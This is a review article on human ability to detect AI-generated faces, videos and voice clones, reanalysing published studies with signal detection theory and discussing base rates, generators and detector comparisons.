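# Human ability to detect deepfakes and AI-generated faces and voices

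## How detection is measured, and what the first studies found

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to pass for a real person. The word entered public use in 2017. Since about 2019, psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people can tell such fakes from real faces, videos and voices using only their eyes and ears. Detection software exists, but much of it cannot work in real time and most people have no access to it. Human judgement therefore remains the first defence, as Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) note in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. For videos alone, published accuracy ranges from 58% to 89%, according to *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Much of this variation comes from which fakes people saw and how researchers scored their answers.

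### The fakes

A synthetic face is a picture of a person who does not exist. Many studies used faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images of faces, the other separates them from photographs, and the generator improves until the other network classifies its images as photographs. The StyleGAN series, from the chip company Nvidia, is the standard GAN for faces. Diffusion models, which are newer, turn random noise into an image step by step, usually to match a text description. Ivory and colleagues took their synthetic faces from Adobe's Firefly, a diffusion model.

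In a face-swapped video, software has replaced the face of the person in real footage with someone else's, frame by frame. Most early video experiments drew on one collection, which Facebook released for its Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020. It holds 23,654 original clips of 960 consenting people and 104,500 fakes made with methods from 2019 or earlier. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) write in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* that the clips have little context, each showing ten seconds of an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial in a nondescript place. Viewers therefore cannot use knowledge of the person or the subject to spot a fake.

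Experiments on voices need to distinguish generic AI voices from clones. Generic text-to-speech software reads any text aloud in a stock voice. Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person by extracting the characteristics of their voice from a recording and using them to generate new speech.

### One item or a pair

In the usual experiment, participants see one item at a time and judge whether it is real or fake. In the alternative, they see a real item and a fake side by side and pick the fake. The chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 50% for pairs, and also for single items when half of them are fake. Groh and colleagues used both designs. In one experiment, 5,524 people chose between a fake clip and the original it was made from. In the other, 9,492 people rated single clips on a slider from full confidence in "not a deepfake" to full confidence in "deepfake".

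The face experiment in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) used single images instead of pairs because people outside a laboratory see one image at a time. Pairs have a different advantage. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) explain that viewers who tend to answer "real" cannot act on that tendency when shown a pair, because one of the two items has to be fake.

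Pairs are also easier to judge than single items, so scores from the two designs are not directly comparable. Under signal detection theory, an unbiased viewer who gets 71% of single items right would get about 78% of pairs right with the same skill.

### Why percent correct misleads

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had 2,203 students rate photographs of real faces and synthetic faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Converted into real-or-fake verdicts, the ratings were right for 67% of the photographs and 31% of the fakes, or 49% overall. The students called about two thirds of the pictures real in both groups, so the gap between 67% and 31% reflects a tendency to answer "real" rather than greater skill at recognizing photographs.

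Researchers separate skill from habit with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. It needs two numbers. H is the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and F is the share of real items that the same viewer calls fake. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the viewer says "fake" to real items exactly as often as to fakes, and cannot separate them at all.

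Suppose viewers A and B each catch 60% of the fakes in a test where half the items are fake. A also calls 60% of the real items fake. A's accuracy is the average of 60% and 40%, which is 50%, and d′ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. B calls only 20% of the real items fake. B's accuracy is the average of 60% and 80%, which is 70%, and d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. The headline "People catch 60% of deepfakes" would fit both viewers, even though A does no better than chance.

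Response bias, the tendency to favor one answer, has its own score: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is about −0.25 for A, who leans toward "fake", and +0.29 for B, who leans toward "real". The sign depends on what counts as a hit. For Gray and colleagues, a hit is a synthetic face that someone calls "not real", which is also the convention used here. For Ivory and colleagues, it is a real face that someone calls real. Switching between the conventions flips the sign of c but doesn't change d′. Ivory and colleagues report −0.24 for faces, and *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) reports +0.52 for videos. Both values mean a bias toward real despite their opposite signs, so describing the direction in words ("toward real", "toward fake") is safer than relying on the sign.

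When participants give ratings instead of verdicts, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen real item gets a higher "real" rating than a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students rating StyleGAN2 faces averaged 0.53.

### When fakes are rare

In most laboratory tests, half the items are fake. Suppose a viewer in such a test catches 60% of the fakes and calls 20% of the real items fake, then judges a feed where only 1 item in 100 is fake. At the same rates, out of 10,000 items, the viewer would catch 60 of the 100 fakes and call 1,980 of the 9,900 real items fake. Only 60 of the viewer's 2,040 "fake" judgments, or about 3%, would be correct.

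Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the general rule, which is Bayes' theorem. With π for the share of items that are fake, the chance that a "fake" verdict is right equals

Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

When π is small, the share of B's accusations that are correct depends mostly on F, the rate of false accusations. Catching every fake would raise that share from 3% to only about 5%, while cutting F from 20% to 2% would raise it to 23%.

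B is not unrealistically weak. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, measured an H of 73% and an F of 28% on clips from the Facebook collection, after removing the most obvious failures. Those rates also give a figure just under 3%. It is less safe to assume that viewers' habits stay the same when fakes are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, describe how people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in bags, in many search tasks. Josephs and colleagues also found that detection dropped when only 20% of the clips were fake. But a viewer who grows reluctant to say "fake" may also mislabel fewer real items, so the 3% illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict results on any actual platform.

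### The early video studies

Before 2020 there was very little research on how well people detect fake moving faces. The only earlier human test that Korshunov and Marcel (2020) cite in *Deepfake detection* used 60 still images. They ran their own study at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, with 60 of its students, scientists and office staff. They picked 60 fakes from the Facebook collection, sorted them by eye into five grades of difficulty according to how visible the rendering artefacts (errors left by the generator) were, and added the 60 originals. Each viewer saw a batch of 40 clips and answered "fake", "real" or "I do not know".

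Viewers correctly identified 71.1% of the "easy" fakes, 24.5% of the "very difficult" ones and 82.2% of the originals. They rarely chose "I do not know". The researchers had graded the clips beforehand, so a decline was expected. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe the 24.5% as below chance, but the same viewers called at most 17.8% of the originals fake, so they were still slightly more suspicious of the hardest fakes than of genuine footage. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.2 or a little more for the hardest grade, against about 1.5 for the "easy" one. Viewers' ability to tell fakes from originals therefore fell to almost nothing, but the score was so far below 50% because they were reluctant to say "fake".

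Köbis and colleagues measured that reluctance directly. They showed 210 people, mostly British, 16 ten-second clips from the same collection, eight real and eight fake, and let them replay the clips as often as they liked. They told participants that each clip had a 50% chance of being fake, and checked that everyone had understood. Accuracy was 57.6% and d′ was 0.48. The group did better than chance on only 5 of the 16 clips. Participants answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, and 14 of them gave that answer to every clip. Together, these rates imply that participants judged about 75% of the real clips and 40% of the fakes correctly. Accuracy on individual fakes ranged from 22% to 75%.

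Participants leaned toward answering "authentic" even after being told that half the clips were fake. Köbis and colleagues suggest that they may have carried over a habit from everyday life, where nearly every video is real. The habit is sensible when fakes are rare, but it lowers their scores on a test where half the clips are fake.

The participants were also overconfident. After each clip, they estimated the probability that they had judged it correctly. The average estimate was between 74% and 83% for every clip, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. They also overestimated their total scores, even though they could earn a bonus for a good estimate. The lowest scorers overestimated most, partly because a low score leaves more room for overestimation. Low motivation does not seem to explain the poor accuracy. Some participants first read a text on the harms of deepfakes and others could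 win £3 for a correct answer, but both groups averaged about 9 correct answers out of 16, the same as the group that got neither. More than three quarters of all participants had rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, so there was little room for the text or the prize to increase it.

The first half of the subtitle of *Fooled twice*, "People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can", is too strong, because d′ was low but clearly above zero. The clips came from a pool of 3,000 that were hardest for detection software, but they may not have been hard for people. The software that Korshunov and Marcel tested did worst on fakes that their human viewers spotted easily. The 58% applies to one selection of face swaps made with 2019 methods, so it doesn't show how well people detect deepfakes in general or those made with the generators of late 2026.

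Researchers studied voices less in those years. *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023) reports that listeners in a 2021 online game by Müller and colleagues scored around 67% on synthetic speech.

### Viewers who know that a fake is coming

In most of these experiments, the researchers tell participants to expect fakes, a weakness that no scoring method can correct. Groh and colleagues announced on their website that half the clips were deepfakes. Korshunov and Marcel showed viewers examples before the test, and expected that an unsuspecting audience would notice far fewer fakes. Ivory and colleagues connect the problem to truth-default theory, which holds that people take things as authentic until something makes them suspicious. Telling participants to look for fakes makes them suspicious from the start. If the theory is right, laboratory studies understate how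 biased people are toward judging things real in everyday life.

Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, tried to get around this with a cover story. They asked 2,016 Americans to rate the communication style of the people in two short clips, again from the Facebook collection. Afterwards, they explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the clips had been real. Participants were right 51% of the time. Lovato and colleagues compared this with the 66% that Groh and colleagues had found among paid participants who knew what to look for. The gap may reflect the difference in what participants knew, but the two studies also used different clips, and the unsuspecting viewers had to judge from memory.

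Lewis and colleagues made a better comparison by randomly assigning British participants to two groups. One group of 361 people watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, while another 354 watched four of those clips and a well-made deepfake of him from 2021. Neither group had been told anything about fakes. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake. Without a warning, the deepfake therefore raised no measurable suspicion. However, the question is a crude measure, since a third of people found something odd in genuine footage, and one polished deepfake of a very famous man cannot represent all deepfakes.

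## Synthetic faces since 2022: from indistinguishable to dependent on the generator

Viewers could spot at least the cruder face swaps in the early video experiments, but for a few years synthetic faces seemed undetectable, largely because of one paper, Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. Its faces came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator. Experiments with other generators have since produced average scores of 43% to 65% on unfamiliar faces, and faces from newer generators are not consistently harder to detect.

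### Three experiments with StyleGAN2

Nightingale and Farid started with 400 StyleGAN2 faces, balanced for gender and race and varied in age. They matched each with a real face from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a large collection of photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A neural network found the most similar photographs, and the researchers then picked one by hand, avoiding pictures with extra clues such as a complex background or other people. The test is hard because StyleGAN2 was trained to imitate photographs from this same collection.

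In the first experiment, 315 people recruited online saw a few labelled examples and then judged 128 faces, half of them synthetic, one at a time and without a time limit. Average accuracy was 48.2% and d′ was −0.09, with no bias toward either answer. The students tested by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also performed near chance, but they leaned toward answering "real".

In the second experiment, 219 new participants learned about common rendering artefacts and were then told after each face whether they had been right. They averaged 59.0%, which was 10.8 percentage points higher than in the first experiment. In later papers, Gray and colleagues report a gain of about 10%, but Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, write that feedback did not improve accuracy. The original figures support Gray and colleagues. Accuracy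 was still low, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.46 for an unbiased viewer. Everyone in the second group received both the training and the feedback, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

White faces were the hardest to classify, and White men were harder than White women. Nightingale and Farid suggested that StyleGAN2 makes the most realistic faces for groups with the most training examples. Miller, Steward and colleagues coded about a thousand of the training photographs and found that roughly seven in ten showed White people. But White women alone made up about a third of those coded, so a shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain why their faces were easier to classify than White men's.

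In the third experiment, 223 people rated faces for trustworthiness from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48, a difference of 7.7%. Nightingale and Farid tentatively suggested that this is because synthetic faces look more average and people tend to trust average-looking faces.

### Faces that pass as real more often than photographs

An overall score near 50% can hide opposite results for different faces. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) tested 124 adults on White faces only and reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data. They found that people judged White StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than they did photographs of White people, an effect they named AI hyperrealism. Synthetic faces of other races did not show this effect.

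Hyperreal faces give a negative d′, whereas indistinguishable faces would give a d′ of zero. A negative d′ means that people respond to some difference between real and synthetic faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Gray and colleagues' study, untrained participants with ordinary face-recognition skills also scored below chance, on faces from the later StyleGAN3.

Miller and colleagues proposed an explanation based on face-space theory, which holds that the mind stores faces as points in a space with many dimensions, with typical faces crowded around the center and distinctive ones further out. A GAN makes its cleanest pictures near the center of what it has learned, and pictures from further out are more likely to look odd. Its faces therefore tend to be ordinary, and ordinary faces seem familiar. If viewers treat familiarity as evidence of a real person, they will pick the synthetic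 face over the photograph.

Miller and colleagues had people rate the faces on 14 attributes. They rated synthetic faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable. According to the British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real*, participants relied on familiarity and memorability, which did not help them, and neglected symmetry, which would have helped. They correctly associated attractiveness with synthetic faces. An algorithm given only the attribute ratings could accurately separate synthetic faces from real ones, so people had noticed enough to do well but had drawn the wrong conclusions. Those who made the most errors were also the most confident.

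### Does averageness explain it?

If averageness makes a synthetic face look real, the most average synthetic faces should fool the most people. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) tested this on 1,200 faces: the 400 photographs and 400 StyleGAN2 faces from 2022, plus 400 from the diffusion model Firefly. Software marked 478 points on each face. The researchers averaged the real faces in each of eight groups (two genders, four races) to make a prototype, then measured how far each face was from its group's prototype.

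Synthetic faces lay closer to the prototypes than real faces did, by about half a standard deviation. This result is solid because the prototypes came from the real faces, which if anything gave the real faces an advantage. StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces did not differ significantly. But averageness did not predict how many people classified a face correctly, with no significant trend in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race.

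The 478 points record the shape of a face but not its skin, gaze or lighting, so a face could look average in ways this method misses, as Ivory and Nightingale acknowledge. Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, instead used neural networks built for face recognition, which also placed synthetic faces nearer the center. Super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognize faces, were more likely to call a face AI-generated the more central it was. Ordinary viewers showed no such pattern in either direction, which is similar to what Ivory and Nightingale found. Synthetic faces seem to be more average than real ones, but there is little sign that this is why most people mistake them for real.

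The explanation fits the trust ratings a little better. Trustworthiness ratings rose with averageness in 10 of the 24 combinations, fell in one and stayed flat in 13. The largest rise was among White female StyleGAN2 faces.

### Other generators, other results

Ivory and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on 20 Firefly faces and 20 of the Flickr photographs. Participants studied labelled examples, practised with feedback, and then saw each face for 2.75 seconds. They got 65.5% right, with a d′ of 0.85. They judged real faces to be real far more often than they did synthetic ones, so there was no hyperrealism. They were somewhat more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (3.83 against 3.51 on a five-point scale). Those who reported paying more attention to skin smoothness were more accurate.

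Participants also rated how much each face would stand out in a crowd. Real faces scored 3.05 out of 5 and synthetic ones 3.18, so the real faces seemed slightly more ordinary. The averageness explanation is based on the opposite pattern. The ratings also conflict with the measurements of facial shape, in which the Firefly faces were more average than the real ones.

Ivory and colleagues give two possible reasons why hyperrealism disappeared. Firefly may make less convincing or more varied faces than StyleGAN2, or hyperrealism may appear only when the faces resemble those the viewer knows best. Miller and colleagues showed White faces to White Americans, whereas Ivory and colleagues used faces of four racial groups, and just over half of their participants were Black.

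*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) compared the Firefly faces with GAN faces and photographs. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that 169 people averaged 58.4% on 96 faces and found the diffusion faces less realistic than those from the older GAN. Because the same people judged both sets, differences between viewers cannot explain the gap. Farid had guessed this before any formal test, writing in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that diffusion faces seemed "slightly less photorealistic". A second group trusted real faces least, so people do not necessarily trust a face less when it looks less real.

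Two further studies don't fit a simple split in which GANs produce hyperreal faces and diffusion models don't. In one, Sulimani and colleagues took 32 White faces from Generated Photos, a website that *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) lists as a GAN source. White faces from a GAN should show hyperrealism most clearly. The researchers matched them with 32 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, converted all the images to greyscale and cropped each to an oval without hair or accessories. The 54 participants correctly classified 64.9% of the synthetic faces and 64.7% of the real ones, with no response bias.

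That result is less surprising because the pictures and the task differed from those of 2022. The real and synthetic faces came from unrelated sources, and participants rated the synthetic ones a full point more attractive on a seven-point scale, so the two sets were not closely matched in every respect. Two thirds of participants said they had relied on skin and other surface texture. Participants had also seen every face twice before classifying it, first to rate its attractiveness and then in a memory test, where they recognized 72.9% of the synthetic faces and 66.6% of the real ones. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had found synthetic faces less memorable.

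The other exception is a diffusion model whose faces were hyperreal. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o with the image generator DALL·E, 96 of the photographs from the 2022 study. They asked it to invent a new person for each while keeping the lighting, background, gender and ethnicity. They then adjusted color, contrast and blur by hand, because the generated images were cleaner than many of the photographs. The 110 participants, none of whom saw both versions of a picture, were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50. Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people appeared equally often in the photographs, so hyperrealism requires neither an all-White set of faces nor a GAN.

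The table shows how often people answered "real" in each study. Some of the rates follow by arithmetic from the published scores.

| Study | Generator | Photographs judged real | Fakes judged real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, no training | StyleGAN2 | 48% | 52% | 48% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | 65% | 35% | 65% |
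| Kramer and colleagues, invented people | GPT-4o with DALL·E | 58% | 72% | 43% |

The share of fakes that passed as real ranges from 35% to 72%. This range is only partly due to the generators, since the studies also differed in their viewers, instructions and editing. For instance, Ivory and colleagues showed viewers labelled examples beforehand, but Kramer and colleagues did not. The comparison by McGuire and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that the generator itself matters.

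### Faces that people know

Unlike an invented face, a fake picture of a celebrity has to resemble a particular person, whose face viewers may have seen hundreds of times. Kramer and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with 100 famous people, mostly Hollywood actors. ChatGPT would not produce images of named celebrities, so they gave it a photograph of each person without the name and asked for a new image of the same person in a different pose.

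Their 115 participants saw the celebrity's name with each picture and scored 52%, not significantly different from chance. Familiarity with the celebrity improved accuracy on real photographs but not on fakes. The researchers' statistical model estimated accuracy at 59% on real photographs and 34% on fakes for the least familiar celebrities, compared with 79% and 29% for the most familiar. d′ rose from about −0.2 to about 0.25.

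Reference pictures helped people detect the fakes. In a further experiment, 127 people judged the same images with a labelled real photograph of the celebrity on either side. Accuracy rose to 58% and d′ to 0.46. People caught 56% of the fakes, up from 32%, but accepted fewer of the genuine pictures as real (62%, down from 70%).

Labels of that kind are rare online, so the last experiment removed them. Another 120 people saw three pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one was fake, or that all were real. They were right 41% of the time, against 25% for random choice among the four answers. The 25% baseline makes their performance look better than it was, because half the line-ups contained no fake and anyone who always answered "all real" would have scored 50%. It is more informative to compare how often people called fake and real pictures fake. They chose the fake in 33% of the line-ups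 that had one. In the all-real line-ups, they wrongly chose one of the three photographs half the time, or about 17% per photograph. A fake was thus about twice as likely as a real picture to be called fake. That is hard to reconcile with the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title, which fits only the experiment in which people saw a single picture with nothing to compare it to.

### What "indistinguishable" can mean

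The faces in these experiments are a selection from what the generators produce. Ivory and Nightingale, whose collection includes the StyleGAN2 faces from 2022, describe how researchers checked the images by hand and removed any with obvious errors. Someone setting up a fake profile can do the same, so the selection is realistic for deliberate deception. But the score of 48% is for StyleGAN2's better pictures, and people would probably do better on unselected ones.

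Even among selected pictures, some are much easier to judge than others. Nightingale told Scientific American that not every generated image in the 2022 study was indistinguishable from a photograph, and participants overwhelmingly recognized some as fakes. An average accuracy of 50% would result if everybody guessed on every face, but also if everybody got the same half of the faces right and the other half wrong.

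Kramer and colleagues could check which of these was closer to the truth, at least for photographs, because they reused 96 from the earlier study. The new participants tended to misjudge the same photographs as Nightingale and Farid's participants had (a correlation of 0.66). Guessing would have produced a correlation near zero. Some genuine photographs look fake to most people, so a different selection of real faces could change a study's score even if the generator stayed the same.

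Viewers also miss recurring flaws in StyleGAN faces because they look mainly at the eyes and mouth. Farid lists several, such as mismatched earrings and impossible structures in the background. StyleGAN places the eyes at the same height and the same distance apart in every picture, which becomes noticeable only when several faces are overlaid.

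## Videos and voices since 2022

Movement can reveal a fake video, for instance when a swapped face flickers. Groh and colleagues tested how well people use such evidence in a study of 15,016 participants, published in PNAS in January 2022. They compared the participants with the detector that had beaten 2,115 other entries in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Later experiments suggest that viewers still have some ability to spot fake videos, even those made by 2026 generators. Listeners' ability to spot voice clones ranges from modest to almost none across studies.

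### People against the best detector of 2020

In the paired experiment, 882 people each judged at least ten pairs, and 82% of them scored above 65%, the detector's accuracy on the challenge's 4,000 test clips. This comparison favors the people, who had the easier task of judging pairs, while the detector judged different clips one at a time.

The single-clip experiment was fairer because people and the detector classified the same 50 challenge clips. The detector was right on 80% of them. The 304 paid participants averaged 66%, and visitors who had found the website themselves averaged 69%. Only 13% of the paid participants beat the detector. Almost all of the gap came from the fakes, of which the detector caught 84% and the paid participants 57%. Both recognized about three quarters of the real clips. But the detector scored 65% on the full set, so these 50 clips were easier for it than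 average.

Crowds did better than individuals. For each clip, Groh and colleagues averaged everyone's confidence ratings and used the answer the average favored. This was correct for 76% of the clips with paid participants, 80% with visitors, and 86% with visitors who had seen at least ten clips. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, so the crowd fails mainly on clips that mislead most people.

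The crowd and the detector rarely failed on the same clips. There were only two fakes that both missed, one of them extremely blurry and the other filmed from a low angle with glare on the woman's glasses. The crowd was right on eight clips where the detector failed, and the detector was right on between five and twelve where the crowd failed, depending on which participants made up the crowd. The detector did slightly better on grainy, blurry or dark footage. It did worse on real clips that showed two people, but viewers had no trouble with these.

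The detector also failed on two fakes from outside the challenge, putting the probability that the videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin were fake at 2% and 8%. Groh and colleagues suggest that its training on face swaps had not prepared it for these videos, in which software had altered the lips to fit new words. Viewers could also consider whether either leader would say such things, or say them in English.

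### Seeing the detector's verdict

After each answer, participants saw the detector's estimate and could revise their own. The paid participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. Revised answers were on average 10.4% more accurate on the 40 clips that the detector had judged correctly, but 2.7% less accurate on the other ten.

The harm was small partly because the detector was seldom badly wrong on these clips. Groh and colleagues' totals imply that about seven of its ten failures were 50–50 estimates and only three were wrong verdicts. The detector was confidently wrong about the two political fakes. After participants saw its estimate, the share who recognized the Kim fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognized the Putin fake fell from 70% to 55%. Participants saw a probability but no sign of whether the detector could handle that kind of video, so they could not tell when to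 ignore the estimate.

### Disrupting face perception

People normally perceive a face as a whole, and they recognize it less well when it is upside down or its parts are misaligned. Groh and colleagues tested whether this kind of perception also helps them detect fakes. They turned some clips upside down, misaligned the top and bottom halves of the face in others, and covered the eyes with a black bar in the rest. Paid participants' accuracy fell from a baseline of 65.5% by about 4 points for the upside-down clips, 6 for the misaligned faces and 4 for the covered eyes. Misalignment and the bar had no measurable effect on the detector.

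Face perception therefore seems to help, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because participants kept more than half of their margin above chance under all three distortions. The upside-down clips are weaker evidence than the others because the detector, which has no human face perception to disrupt, also did 12 points worse on them.

### Comparisons depend on the detector's training

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that people did much worse than a detector on images but better than two detectors on videos. Software scored 97% on the StyleGAN2 faces and photographs on which students scored 49%. In a second study, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips from the Facebook collection. They scored 63%, while the better of two video detectors scored 49%. The researchers suggest that people benefit more than software from the extra cues in videos.

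The detectors' training may explain as much. The image detector dated from about 2020, like StyleGAN2, and was suited to the traces that GANs leave. The video detectors dated from 2018 and 2019, about the same age as the fake videos, and the researchers deliberately chose ones that had not been trained on the Facebook collection. That is a reasonable test of how well old software detects unfamiliar fakes, but it provides little evidence about the best detectors of 2026. The challenge winner, which had been trained on the Facebook collection, beat most of Groh and colleagues' participants on clips from it.

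The 49% accuracy also makes the video detector look better than it was. It labelled 83% of the fakes as fake, but also 86% of the real clips. The students caught 50% of the fakes and recognized 75% of the real clips, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.67.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports a wider comparison, of 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of videos. People were again more accurate on both sets, and their lead was larger on everyday scenes filmed with mobile phones. The challenge winner had done slightly better than people on poor footage, so low quality does not consistently favor either people or detectors.

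### Videos generated from scratch

Most of these fakes alter a face in real footage, but newer models generate the whole scene from a text description or a starting picture. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven such models, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, to make clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The models were released between July 2025 and March 2026.

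An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips from this set and from two older ones, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which contain face swaps and animated faces. Every session mixed clips from all three sets. Half the clips were fake, but participants did not know the proportion. The d′ values below are calculated from the published percentages.

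| Set | Real clips judged real | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 74.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 69.8% | 1.13 |
| DF26 | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.77 |

Participants called 52.6% of the fake DF26 clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones, and their overall accuracy was about 64%. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call 52.6% "barely above chance" and use the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

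The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3. When it started from the first frame of a real video, participants identified its clips as fake only 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% of those from Wan 2.6. Newer generators don't always make more convincing fakes, as participants caught 41.7% of the clips from HifiFace and 43.5% of those from InSwapper, both older face-swapping tools. Most of these figures are based on between 40 and 130 answers, so small differences mean little, but the overall range is wide.

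The 64% is also nearly the same as the 63% that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues measured on fakes about six years older. But the two studies used different viewers and clips, which can hide a trend. The comparison within DF26 is more useful because the same people, in the same sessions, found the new fakes harder on average. They might have done better with sound, because they could have checked whether the lips matched the words.

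Software did not clearly beat people. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The best reached an AUC of 0.70 on DF26, while the human d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71. Retraining that detector on clips from one new generator raised its average on a subset of the videos from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on clips from another generator lowered the average to 0.72.

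### Voice clones

Listeners did fairly well with older speech generators. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that listeners misjudged about a quarter of clips on average. Averaged across many listeners, the answers were about as good as those of a detector trained for the task. However, the clips came from only one English speaker and one Chinese speaker.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. A political consultant's associate had used the same service in January 2024 to fake a phone message from President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The researchers tested whether the clones sounded like the people they imitated and, separately, whether they sounded human.

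In the likeness test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of different real speakers, even though the researchers had chosen speakers with similar voices, so a general tendency to answer "same" does not explain the result.

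Another 300 listeners judged single clips. They identified 60.8% of the clones as AI-generated and 67.4% of the real voices as real, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. So they could often recognize a cloned voice, but not reliably enough to depend on their judgment during a phone call.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also used ElevenLabs, in 2024, but their listeners scored much lower. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and a clone of each. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human, and their d′ of 0.10 was not significantly different from zero. Another 50 listeners, who heard the same real recordings alongside 40 generic AI voices, had a d′ of 1.30. The clones were not hyperrealistic as a group, although some sounded more real than the person they copied.

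Differences in the recordings may explain why Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better than Lavan and colleagues' listeners with clones from the same company. Lavan and colleagues used only sentences read aloud, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and artificial clips. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech. The six clips that all their listeners judged correctly were real, and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for spontaneous speech and 56.7% for scripted speech. The spontaneous clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

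### Do listeners trust real speech less?

Müller ran an online listening game in 2021, and Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report on a larger version with newer fakes. Players hear a clip, decide whether it is real, and then see the correct answer. The 2021 game had 472 players and 13 speech generators. The new one had 1,768 players and 138 generators. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. (The 67% for the 2021 game quoted earlier comes from a later review, so these figures are the safer ones.)

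Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the errors in synthetic speech but have become more distrustful of real recordings. The percentages do not support the first half of that conclusion, because they imply that d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 while players went from no bias to a slight bias toward "fake". Players caught almost as many fakes as before because they were more willing to call any recording fake. If they had stayed unbiased, with a d′ of 0.9, they would have correctly identified about 68% of both fake and real recordings.

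The 71.2% average for fakes combines results from very different generators. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older family of generators, 61.3% from commercial services, and 65.9% from models that generate speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The game also played easy fakes less often, so the average is not the accuracy on a typical generator.

Growing distrust could explain the large fall in accuracy on real speech, but so could the change in the real recordings. Müller and Choong drew them from three collections, at least one of which appeared only after the 2021 game. If the newer recordings sounded less natural, players would have called more of them fake without having become more suspicious in general.

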